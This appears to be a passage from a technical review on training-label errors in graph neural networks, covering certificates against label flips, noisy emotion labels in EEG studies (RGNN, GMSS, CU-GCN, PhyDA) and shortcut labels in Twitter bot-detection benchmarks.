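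The robustness ranking of architectures depends on the graph. On Polblogs with 10% of labels flipped, SGC (a GCN without the ReLU function) kept 89.6% of its predictions, while the ordinary GCN kept 42.4%. On Citeseer, SGC was among the less robust models overall, and GraphSAGE ranked best. Many of the other differences are smaller than the spread across the five random seeds.

Using the graph helped against small numbers of label flips. On Cora-ML, with one flip allowed and the worst case chosen separately for each node, 79.1% of test nodes had a correct prediction that couldn't change under APPNP, a GNN that spreads its predictions along the edges, compared with 22.7% under a network that ignores the edges.

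The results are much worse with more classes. On the full Citeseer graph, with six classes and 120 training labels, a GCN classified 66% of the tested nodes correctly. Only 10.7% of nodes were still classified correctly under every possible single label flip, and none were under every possible pair of flips.

Computing time limits the method to graphs about the size of Cora-ML. A collective certificate for its two-class version took 4.2 hours on average and in rare cases up to three days.

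### A certificate from a vote

A newer certificate works with ordinary GNNs but requires training many of them. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) assign each training label to one of *k* groups using a hash function, which turns a node's features into a number. They train one GNN per group, and the GNNs vote on each prediction.

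A node's group depends only on its features, so changing its label affects one GNN and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 80 GNNs vote on a PubMed paper, 50 for type 2, 20 for type 1 and 10 for the remaining class. Each changed label can move at most one vote from type 2 to type 1. After 14 changes, type 2 still leads by at least 36 to 34, so the prediction has a certificate for 14 changes. With *k* GNNs, no prediction can have a certificate for more than *k*/2 changes.

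Splitting the labels into groups leaves each GNN with very few. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each group had about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues therefore let each group generate extra labels, first by label propagation and then from a GNN's most confident predictions. This typically brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80%. The proof still holds because each group uses only its own labels, so a wrong label may produce many wrong extra labels, but only within one group.

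Gosch and colleagues apply the same idea to added or deleted edges by dividing the edges into groups, often 800, and generating extra edges between nodes that probably share a class. A network that ignores edges is unaffected by such changes, so this certificate is useful only when the vote is more accurate than that network, as it was on Cora-ML and PubMed. When labels and edges could both change at once, the smaller graphs could be divided into only about ten groups, and hardly any predictions were certified against even one change.

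On the two-class Cora-ML graph with 5% of labels changed, 66.5 ± 17.8% of test nodes had a correct, certified prediction under the vote, compared with 68.7 ± 6.8% under the exact certificate for wide networks. With 10% changed, the figures were 36.2 ± 1.4% and 32.6 ± 2.0%.

The vote's main advantage is scale. Its label certificate works on ogbn-arxiv with about 9,600 training labels, although the edge certificate is too slow there. But the method needs homophily. In synthetic graphs, it began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did.

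The guarantee still covers only a small share of the labels. On Cora-ML, with 843 training labels and 80 groups, it can cover at most 40 changes, or 4.7%.

### What the guarantee covers

Certificates can be useful even if nobody is attacking the data. If at most five training labels are wrong, correcting them all changes at most five labels, so a prediction with a certificate for five changes would stay the same. For this, you need to know an upper limit on the number of errors, but not which labels are wrong.

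However, a stable prediction may still be wrong, as with a model that always predicts "type 2". Researchers often report certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both guaranteed to be stable and correct. They judge correctness by the recorded test labels, so errors in those labels distort certified accuracy as they do ordinary accuracy.

The guarantee also applies only to the model in the proof. A finite network's predictions approach those of an infinitely wide one as its layers grow, but Sabanayagam and colleagues can't calculate how wide a particular GNN must be for the approximation to be good enough. The approximation assumes the kernel stays fixed during training, whereas Jamadandi and colleagues found that it changed when they trained GCNs. The vote's certificate covers the whole group of GNNs, not a single GCN trained on all the labels. It also requires training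 to be exactly repeatable, because otherwise votes could differ between runs with the same labels.

Both certificates apply only if the same nodes are labelled and the model's settings don't change. With corrected labels, a researcher might have chosen a different learning rate, which could change the predictions despite the certificate.

### Certified figures and random noise

The table compares three kinds of evidence for GCNs on similar citation graphs.

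| Evidence | No labels changed | 10% changed | 30% changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with random flips on Cora (Wang and colleagues) | 80.7% | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy with chosen flips on Cora-ML (Bissessur and colleagues) | 82.7% | 64.7% | 46.3% |
| Predictions that no flips can change on two-class Cora-ML (Sabanayagam and colleagues) | 100% | 55.6% | 41.6% |

With 10% of labels changed, random flips lowered accuracy by about 2 points and chosen flips lowered it by 18. In the worst case, 44% of the wide network's predictions could change. Some of those changes could correct wrong predictions, so the 44% is not a loss of accuracy. That figure also comes from a model with only 20 training labels, so each flip matters more than in the other two experiments.

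Real raters' errors probably do more damage than random flips but less than worst-case flips. Shared misconceptions can be much more harmful than random errors, as the language model's labels were on the History graph, but they aren't chosen to do as much harm as possible. For a dataset with ordinary rating errors, the certified figures are therefore likely to be too pessimistic, and the random-noise figures too optimistic.

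## Applied studies: graph models trained on human-rated labels

Researchers train GNNs on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, in which electrodes on the scalp measure voltage changes from the brain, to predict what a person felt while watching a film clip. Nobody can check what the person felt, whereas anyone who doubts a label in a citation graph can read the paper and form an opinion.

Each electrode is a node. Its features are usually five numbers per second, each describing how irregular the signal is in one frequency band. The recordings contain no edges, so researchers derive them from the distances between electrodes or let the model learn them. A readout merges the nodes, and the model predicts one emotion for the whole graph.

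| Dataset | People | Electrodes | What they watched | Classes | Usual label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEED | 15 | 62 | 15 film clips of about 4 minutes, in three sessions | Positive, neutral, negative | The clip's category |
| SEED-IV | 15 | 62 | 24 film clips of about 2 minutes per session, three sessions | Neutral, sad, fear, happy | The clip's category |
| DEAP | 32 | 32 | 40 one-minute music videos | High or low arousal | The viewer's own rating |

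Researchers cut the recordings into one-second windows and give each window the label of its clip. One person's session in SEED yields about 3,400 windows but only 15 labels. If one clip fails to evoke the intended emotion, about 10,000 windows across all people and sessions get the same wrong label. These errors are much harder to average out than random ones.

### The intended emotion and the reported one

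SEED's creators took the labels from the content of the clips, according to *Investigating the Use of Pretrained Convolutional Neural Network*. Viewers also filled in a questionnaire after each clip, but *Interpretable Cross-Subject EEG-Based Emotion Recognition Using Channel-Wise Features* ignores their answers because the clips are edited to evoke one clear emotion. For DEAP, the same study uses the viewers' own ratings because music videos are ambiguous and may evoke different emotions in different people.

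Emotion labels can be wrong whether they come from the clip's category or from the viewer's own rating. The category "sad" is wrong for a viewer who was bored by a sad scene. A viewer's own rating depends on memory and on how that person uses the scale. DEAP's ratings run from 1 to 9, and studies often count anything above 5 as "high", so a viewer who would answer 5 one day and 6 the next moves into the "high" class.

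Published reliability figures for the SEED and DEAP labels seem to be lacking. The closest evidence comes from another collection of film clips. *A naturalistic database for understanding individual differences in affective responses* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.99 for ratings of positive emotion, where 1 is perfect reliability. But this is the reliability of an average over many viewers. If *k* people rate each clip and their average has reliability *R*, the reliability of one person's rating is

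$$r = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R}$$

With 50 raters, for example, an *R* of 0.99 would mean an *r* of only 0.66. Individual ratings do vary, even for the clip from *The Green Mile*, which had the highest average for negative emotion (2.19 on a scale from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1.0). A clip's category can therefore describe an audience very reliably but a single viewer much less reliably, and the electrodes record a single viewer's brain.

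*Discrimination of emotional states from scalp- and intracranial EEG* usefully lists each clip's standard label, which came from what an earlier audience reported feeling, next to the labels that the study's own participants chose. Readers can then see where the two differ.

### RGNN: a distribution in place of one label

Zhong, Wang and Miao (2019), in *EEG-Based Emotion Recognition Using Regularized Graph Neural Networks*, introduced RGNN, which they believed to be the first model in this field to address noisy emotion labels. The edge between two electrodes starts weaker the further apart they are. Nine extra edges join matching electrodes on the left and right of the head, and training then adjusts all the edges.

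RGNN replaces each label with a probability distribution over the emotions. A setting ε controls how much probability moves away from the recorded class. These are the distributions for SEED when ε is 0.2, the value that usually worked best:

| Recorded label | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Positive | 0 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

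The zeros reflect an assumption that viewers rarely feel the opposite of the intended emotion. For SEED-IV, Zhong and colleagues compared emotions by how pleasant and how intense viewers had rated them. Sad and happy differ in both respects, so a "happy" label gives no probability to "sad" but gives some to "fear", which is intense like happy.

RGNN gives every "positive" window the same label distribution, regardless of how the viewer responded, whereas soft labels based on several raters vary from item to item. The method discourages the model from becoming certain of any label, but it can't identify which labels are wrong.

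Without this component, which softens the emotion labels, accuracy on new people fell from 85.3% to 82.3% on SEED and from 73.8% to 70.8% on SEED-IV. Zhong and colleagues take the gain as confirmation that viewers don't always feel the intended emotion. That may well be true, but the gain is weak evidence for it, because softened labels can also reduce overfitting when every label is correct. The paper doesn't compare its distributions with ordinary label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the other classes.

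The paper reports tuning ε for each experiment but describes only training and test sets. If ε was chosen for the highest test accuracy, the full model had an advantage over the version without the component. The gain is also small compared with the variation between people. With 15 people and standard deviations of 6.7 and 8.8 points on SEED, each average has a standard error of about two points. Both versions were tested on the same people, so a person-by-person comparison would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

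### GMSS: extra tasks with known answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *GMSS*, try to make the model less dependent on emotion labels by giving it three other tasks:

- **Spatial puzzle.** The program divides the electrodes into ten brain regions and shuffles them in one of 128 chosen orders. The model has to identify the order.
- **Frequency puzzle.** The program shuffles the five frequency bands, and the model identifies which of the 120 possible orders it used.
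- **Contrastive learning.** The model learns to give similar representations to shuffled versions of the same window and different ones to other windows.

The answers to these tasks are always correct because the program does the shuffling. The tasks help only if the patterns that solve the puzzles are also useful for recognising emotions.

In one experiment, GMSS learned its representations from the three tasks alone, and only a simple final classifier used the emotion labels. This version was 76.0% accurate on new people in SEED, compared with 86.5% when the emotion labels also shaped the representations. On SEED-IV, the accuracies were 62.1% and 73.5%. Using the labels throughout training therefore made GMSS much better at predicting labels of the same kind.

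Li and colleagues say that the extra tasks reduce the problem of noisy labels, but they never measure this. They don't add wrong labels, and their ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a model) only drops one or two of the three tasks, always testing on people seen in training. On SEED, the versions with one task scored 85.9% to 88.8%, the versions with two scored 92.9% to 95.0%, and the full GMSS model scored 96.5%. This is good evidence that the tasks work better together. But the ablation doesn't include GMSS with no extra tasks, and DGCNN, an earlier GNN without any of them, had a published accuracy of 90.4%, higher than every one-task version.

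### The connectivity-uncertainty model: mixing two recordings

*Graph Convolutional Network with Connectivity Uncertainty for EEG-based Emotion Recognition* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CU-GCN, a model in which "uncertainty" refers to the graph's edges. It learns how likely each connection is to be useful and switches connections on and off at random during training, separately for each layer and frequency band.

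A different component, graph mixup, deals with the labels by blending the features, edges and labels of two training examples. A blend of 70% a "positive" window and 30% a "neutral" one is labeled 70% positive and 30% neutral. A wrong label then usually counts for only part of an example. Like RGNN, the method doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

The paper's text reports a 0.2 to 0.3% improvement from mixup, but its ablation table shows larger gains. Without mixup, accuracy on new people falls from 87.1% to 85.5% on SEED and from 74.5% to 72.6% on SEED-IV. Mixup also creates many new training examples, which would probably help even with perfect labels.

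### Known people, new people and the same clips

The table compares the published accuracies (%) of the three models with those of a support vector machine that ignores the edges.

| Model | SEED, known people | SEED, new people | SEED-IV, known people | SEED-IV, new people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 84.0 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 38.0 |
| RGNN | 94.2 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
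| GMSS | 96.5 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 73.5 |
| CU-GCN | 95.7 | 87.1 | 77.4 | 74.5 |

When tested on new people, the three GNNs score within one point of each other on SEED-IV and within two on SEED. With standard deviations of 5 to 8 points across 15 people, these scores don't establish a ranking. RGNN also had an advantage because it trained on the test person's unlabelled recordings. Without those recordings, it scored 81.9% on SEED and 71.7% on SEED-IV.

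Scores are higher for people whose data the model trained on, but they are based on very few clips. For SEED, the model trains on nine clips from a session and is tested on the other six. Windows from one clip resemble each other, so misjudging a single clip can lower a person's score by about 17 points.

The test on known people uses clips that the model hasn't seen, while the test on new people uses clips from the training set, because all 15 viewers in SEED watched the same ones. Neither test combines new people with new clips, which is what a practical emotion detector would face.

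Because participants watched the same clips, a label error can appear in both the training and test data. If a "negative" clip left most viewers unmoved, for example, the 14 training participants and the test participant would all have the same wrong label for it. A model that recognised brain activity typical of that clip, perhaps a response to its sounds and images, would be scored as correct without detecting any emotion. This shared error between model and labels would raise the measured score.

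It also changes what a very high score means. If, for illustration, clips evoked the intended emotion in 85% of windows, a model that read feelings perfectly would score 85% against the clip categories. GMSS's 96.5% on known people would then include at least 11.5 points from windows where the viewer felt something else. A model that detects the category of a film may still be useful. Researchers could test the difference with fairly little work by scoring the same predictions against both the clip categories and the questionnaires that SEED's viewers filled in, but none of the three papers does this.

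### What work since 2024 has added

Much recent work is meant to make published scores comparable. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LibEER*, put 17 models into one code library and criticised common testing practice. Many studies have no validation set, and some put windows from the same clip into both training and test sets, so the model is tested on near-copies of its training data. RGNN, GMSS and CU-GCN avoid the second mistake by splitting the data by clip or by person.

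*LibEMER* (2025) did the same for models that combine EEG with other signals. On SEED, its four reproductions of published models, all tested on known people, scored 8 to 10 points lower than the original papers reported. It accepted a reproduction only if the result was within 10% of the published one, so larger gaps wouldn't appear in its table. Gao and colleagues found a smaller gap when they re-ran RGNN on known people in SEED-IV, getting 75.9% instead of the published 79.4%. Their own model scored 77.4%, which is higher than their RGNN result but lower than the published one.

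Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Prior-Driven Label Enhancement for Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition*, used the LibEER code to test a relabelling method, PhyDA, on new people. It works as follows:

1. For each training person, estimate a noise score from how quickly the EEG signal's power falls as frequency rises.
2. Treat that share of the person's windows as unusual, and train a simple classifier on the rest.
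3. Flag windows that look unusual and whose label the classifier finds improbable.
4. Replace each flagged label with a mixture of the recorded label and the classifier's prediction.

Suppose a flagged window has the label "positive", and the classifier gives it probabilities of 30% for positive, 60% for neutral and 10% for negative. The recorded label gets a weight of 0.3 and the prediction 0.7, so the new label is 51% positive, 42% neutral and 7% negative.

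With a recent GNN as the base model, PhyDA raised accuracy from 70.5% to 72.9% on SEED and from 48.1% to 51.5% on SEED-IV. It also helped on average across seven types of neural network. Two general methods from image classification, DivideMix and Co-learning, mostly lowered accuracy, much as general methods did on citation graphs. However, Zhu and colleagues had switched off DivideMix's image-specific steps, an important part of its design. PhyDA's lead over two methods designed for EEG was not statistically significant.

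The explanation for PhyDA's gains is less convincing than the gains. Zhu and colleagues argue that label noise differs from person to person because the labels are self-reports. That is true of DEAP, but according to the descriptions above, SEED's labels come from the clips. Zhu and colleagues' own account of SEED-IV has exactly six clips per emotion, which suggests that its labels do too. A clip's label can still be wrong for some viewers and right for others, so the method may work for a slightly different reason.

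The noise score also measures the signal rather than the label. A loose electrode spoils a recording without changing what the viewer felt. Since the score compares a person's electrodes only with one another, it stays the same if all the differences between them grow or shrink by the same factor, so somebody with 62 good electrodes could get the same score as somebody with many bad ones. When Zhu and colleagues used a fixed value of 10% for everyone instead, the GNN still reached 50.5% on SEED-IV, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on the score.

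The base GNN's 70.5% is also far below the 85% to 87% in the older papers, and its 48.1% is far below their 74%. The models and settings differ, so the gaps could have several causes. Zhu and colleagues used the library's default settings instead of tuning each model, which probably explains some of the difference.

Dan, Zhu and Zhou (2026) use a different kind of graph in *Prototypical graph based deep label propagation with semantic augmentation*, linking recordings to a typical example of each emotion. They report that their method is robust to label noise, but the significance of that result depends on the kind of noise. Wrong labels scattered over single windows would be the easy case, because the correct labels on the clip's other 200 or so windows outweigh them. Mislabeling a few whole clips would be closer to the errors that worry researchers in this field.

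### Automated accounts on Twitter

Detecting automated accounts (bots) on Twitter, now X, is a node classification task when the model uses the connections between accounts. People label some accounts by hand and others with simple rules. For example, the creators of some datasets counted celebrities as human and treated followers bought online and accounts that posted blacklisted links as bots.

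Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, trained decision trees with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions. On nearly every dataset for which they found published results, the trees' accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best published model's, and usually within five. On one popular dataset, a single question gave 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had used the word "earthquake", which worked because the human accounts came from an earlier study of natural disasters.

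On TwiBot-2020, the best model Hays and colleagues found was a GNN with about 87% accuracy. A rule that calls verified accounts human and all others bots reached 82%. The dataset's creators started from well-known verified users and followed links outwards. They automatically labelled every verified account human and discarded other accounts if the crowdworkers disagreed too much.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the GNN adds. The rule classifies every bot correctly, because no verified account is labelled a bot. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on bots and on humans, is 80%, so it must classify 60% of the humans correctly. Bots make up 56% of the dataset, so about 76% of the unverified accounts are bots. If the GNN is right on every verified account, its accuracy on the unverified ones is about 82%, only six points better than always answering "bot".

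The GNN's six-point advantage may not come from recognising bots. Hays and colleagues expect many verified users to follow one another, so a GNN could learn how close an account is to the starting users. Other unverified people might be far from those users. Reporting accuracy on unverified accounts and on accounts from a separate crawl would show how much of the GNN's advantage remains.

Simpler models transfer poorly between datasets. Hays and colleagues trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. On TwiBot-2020, balanced accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing. Most of the datasets on which the forests did well shared accounts or collection methods with the others. The forests used only a few counts, such as numbers of followers and posts, and the study didn't test GNNs this way. A GNN might transfer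 better, but many of the datasets don't include the links it would need.

Hays and colleagues treat the recorded labels as correct in their experiments, so their results don't give an error rate for the labels. They cite evidence that annotators tend to see accounts with opposing political opinions as bots. Annotators who share that tendency would agree with one another, and a GNN could learn it easily because people with similar opinions often follow each other.
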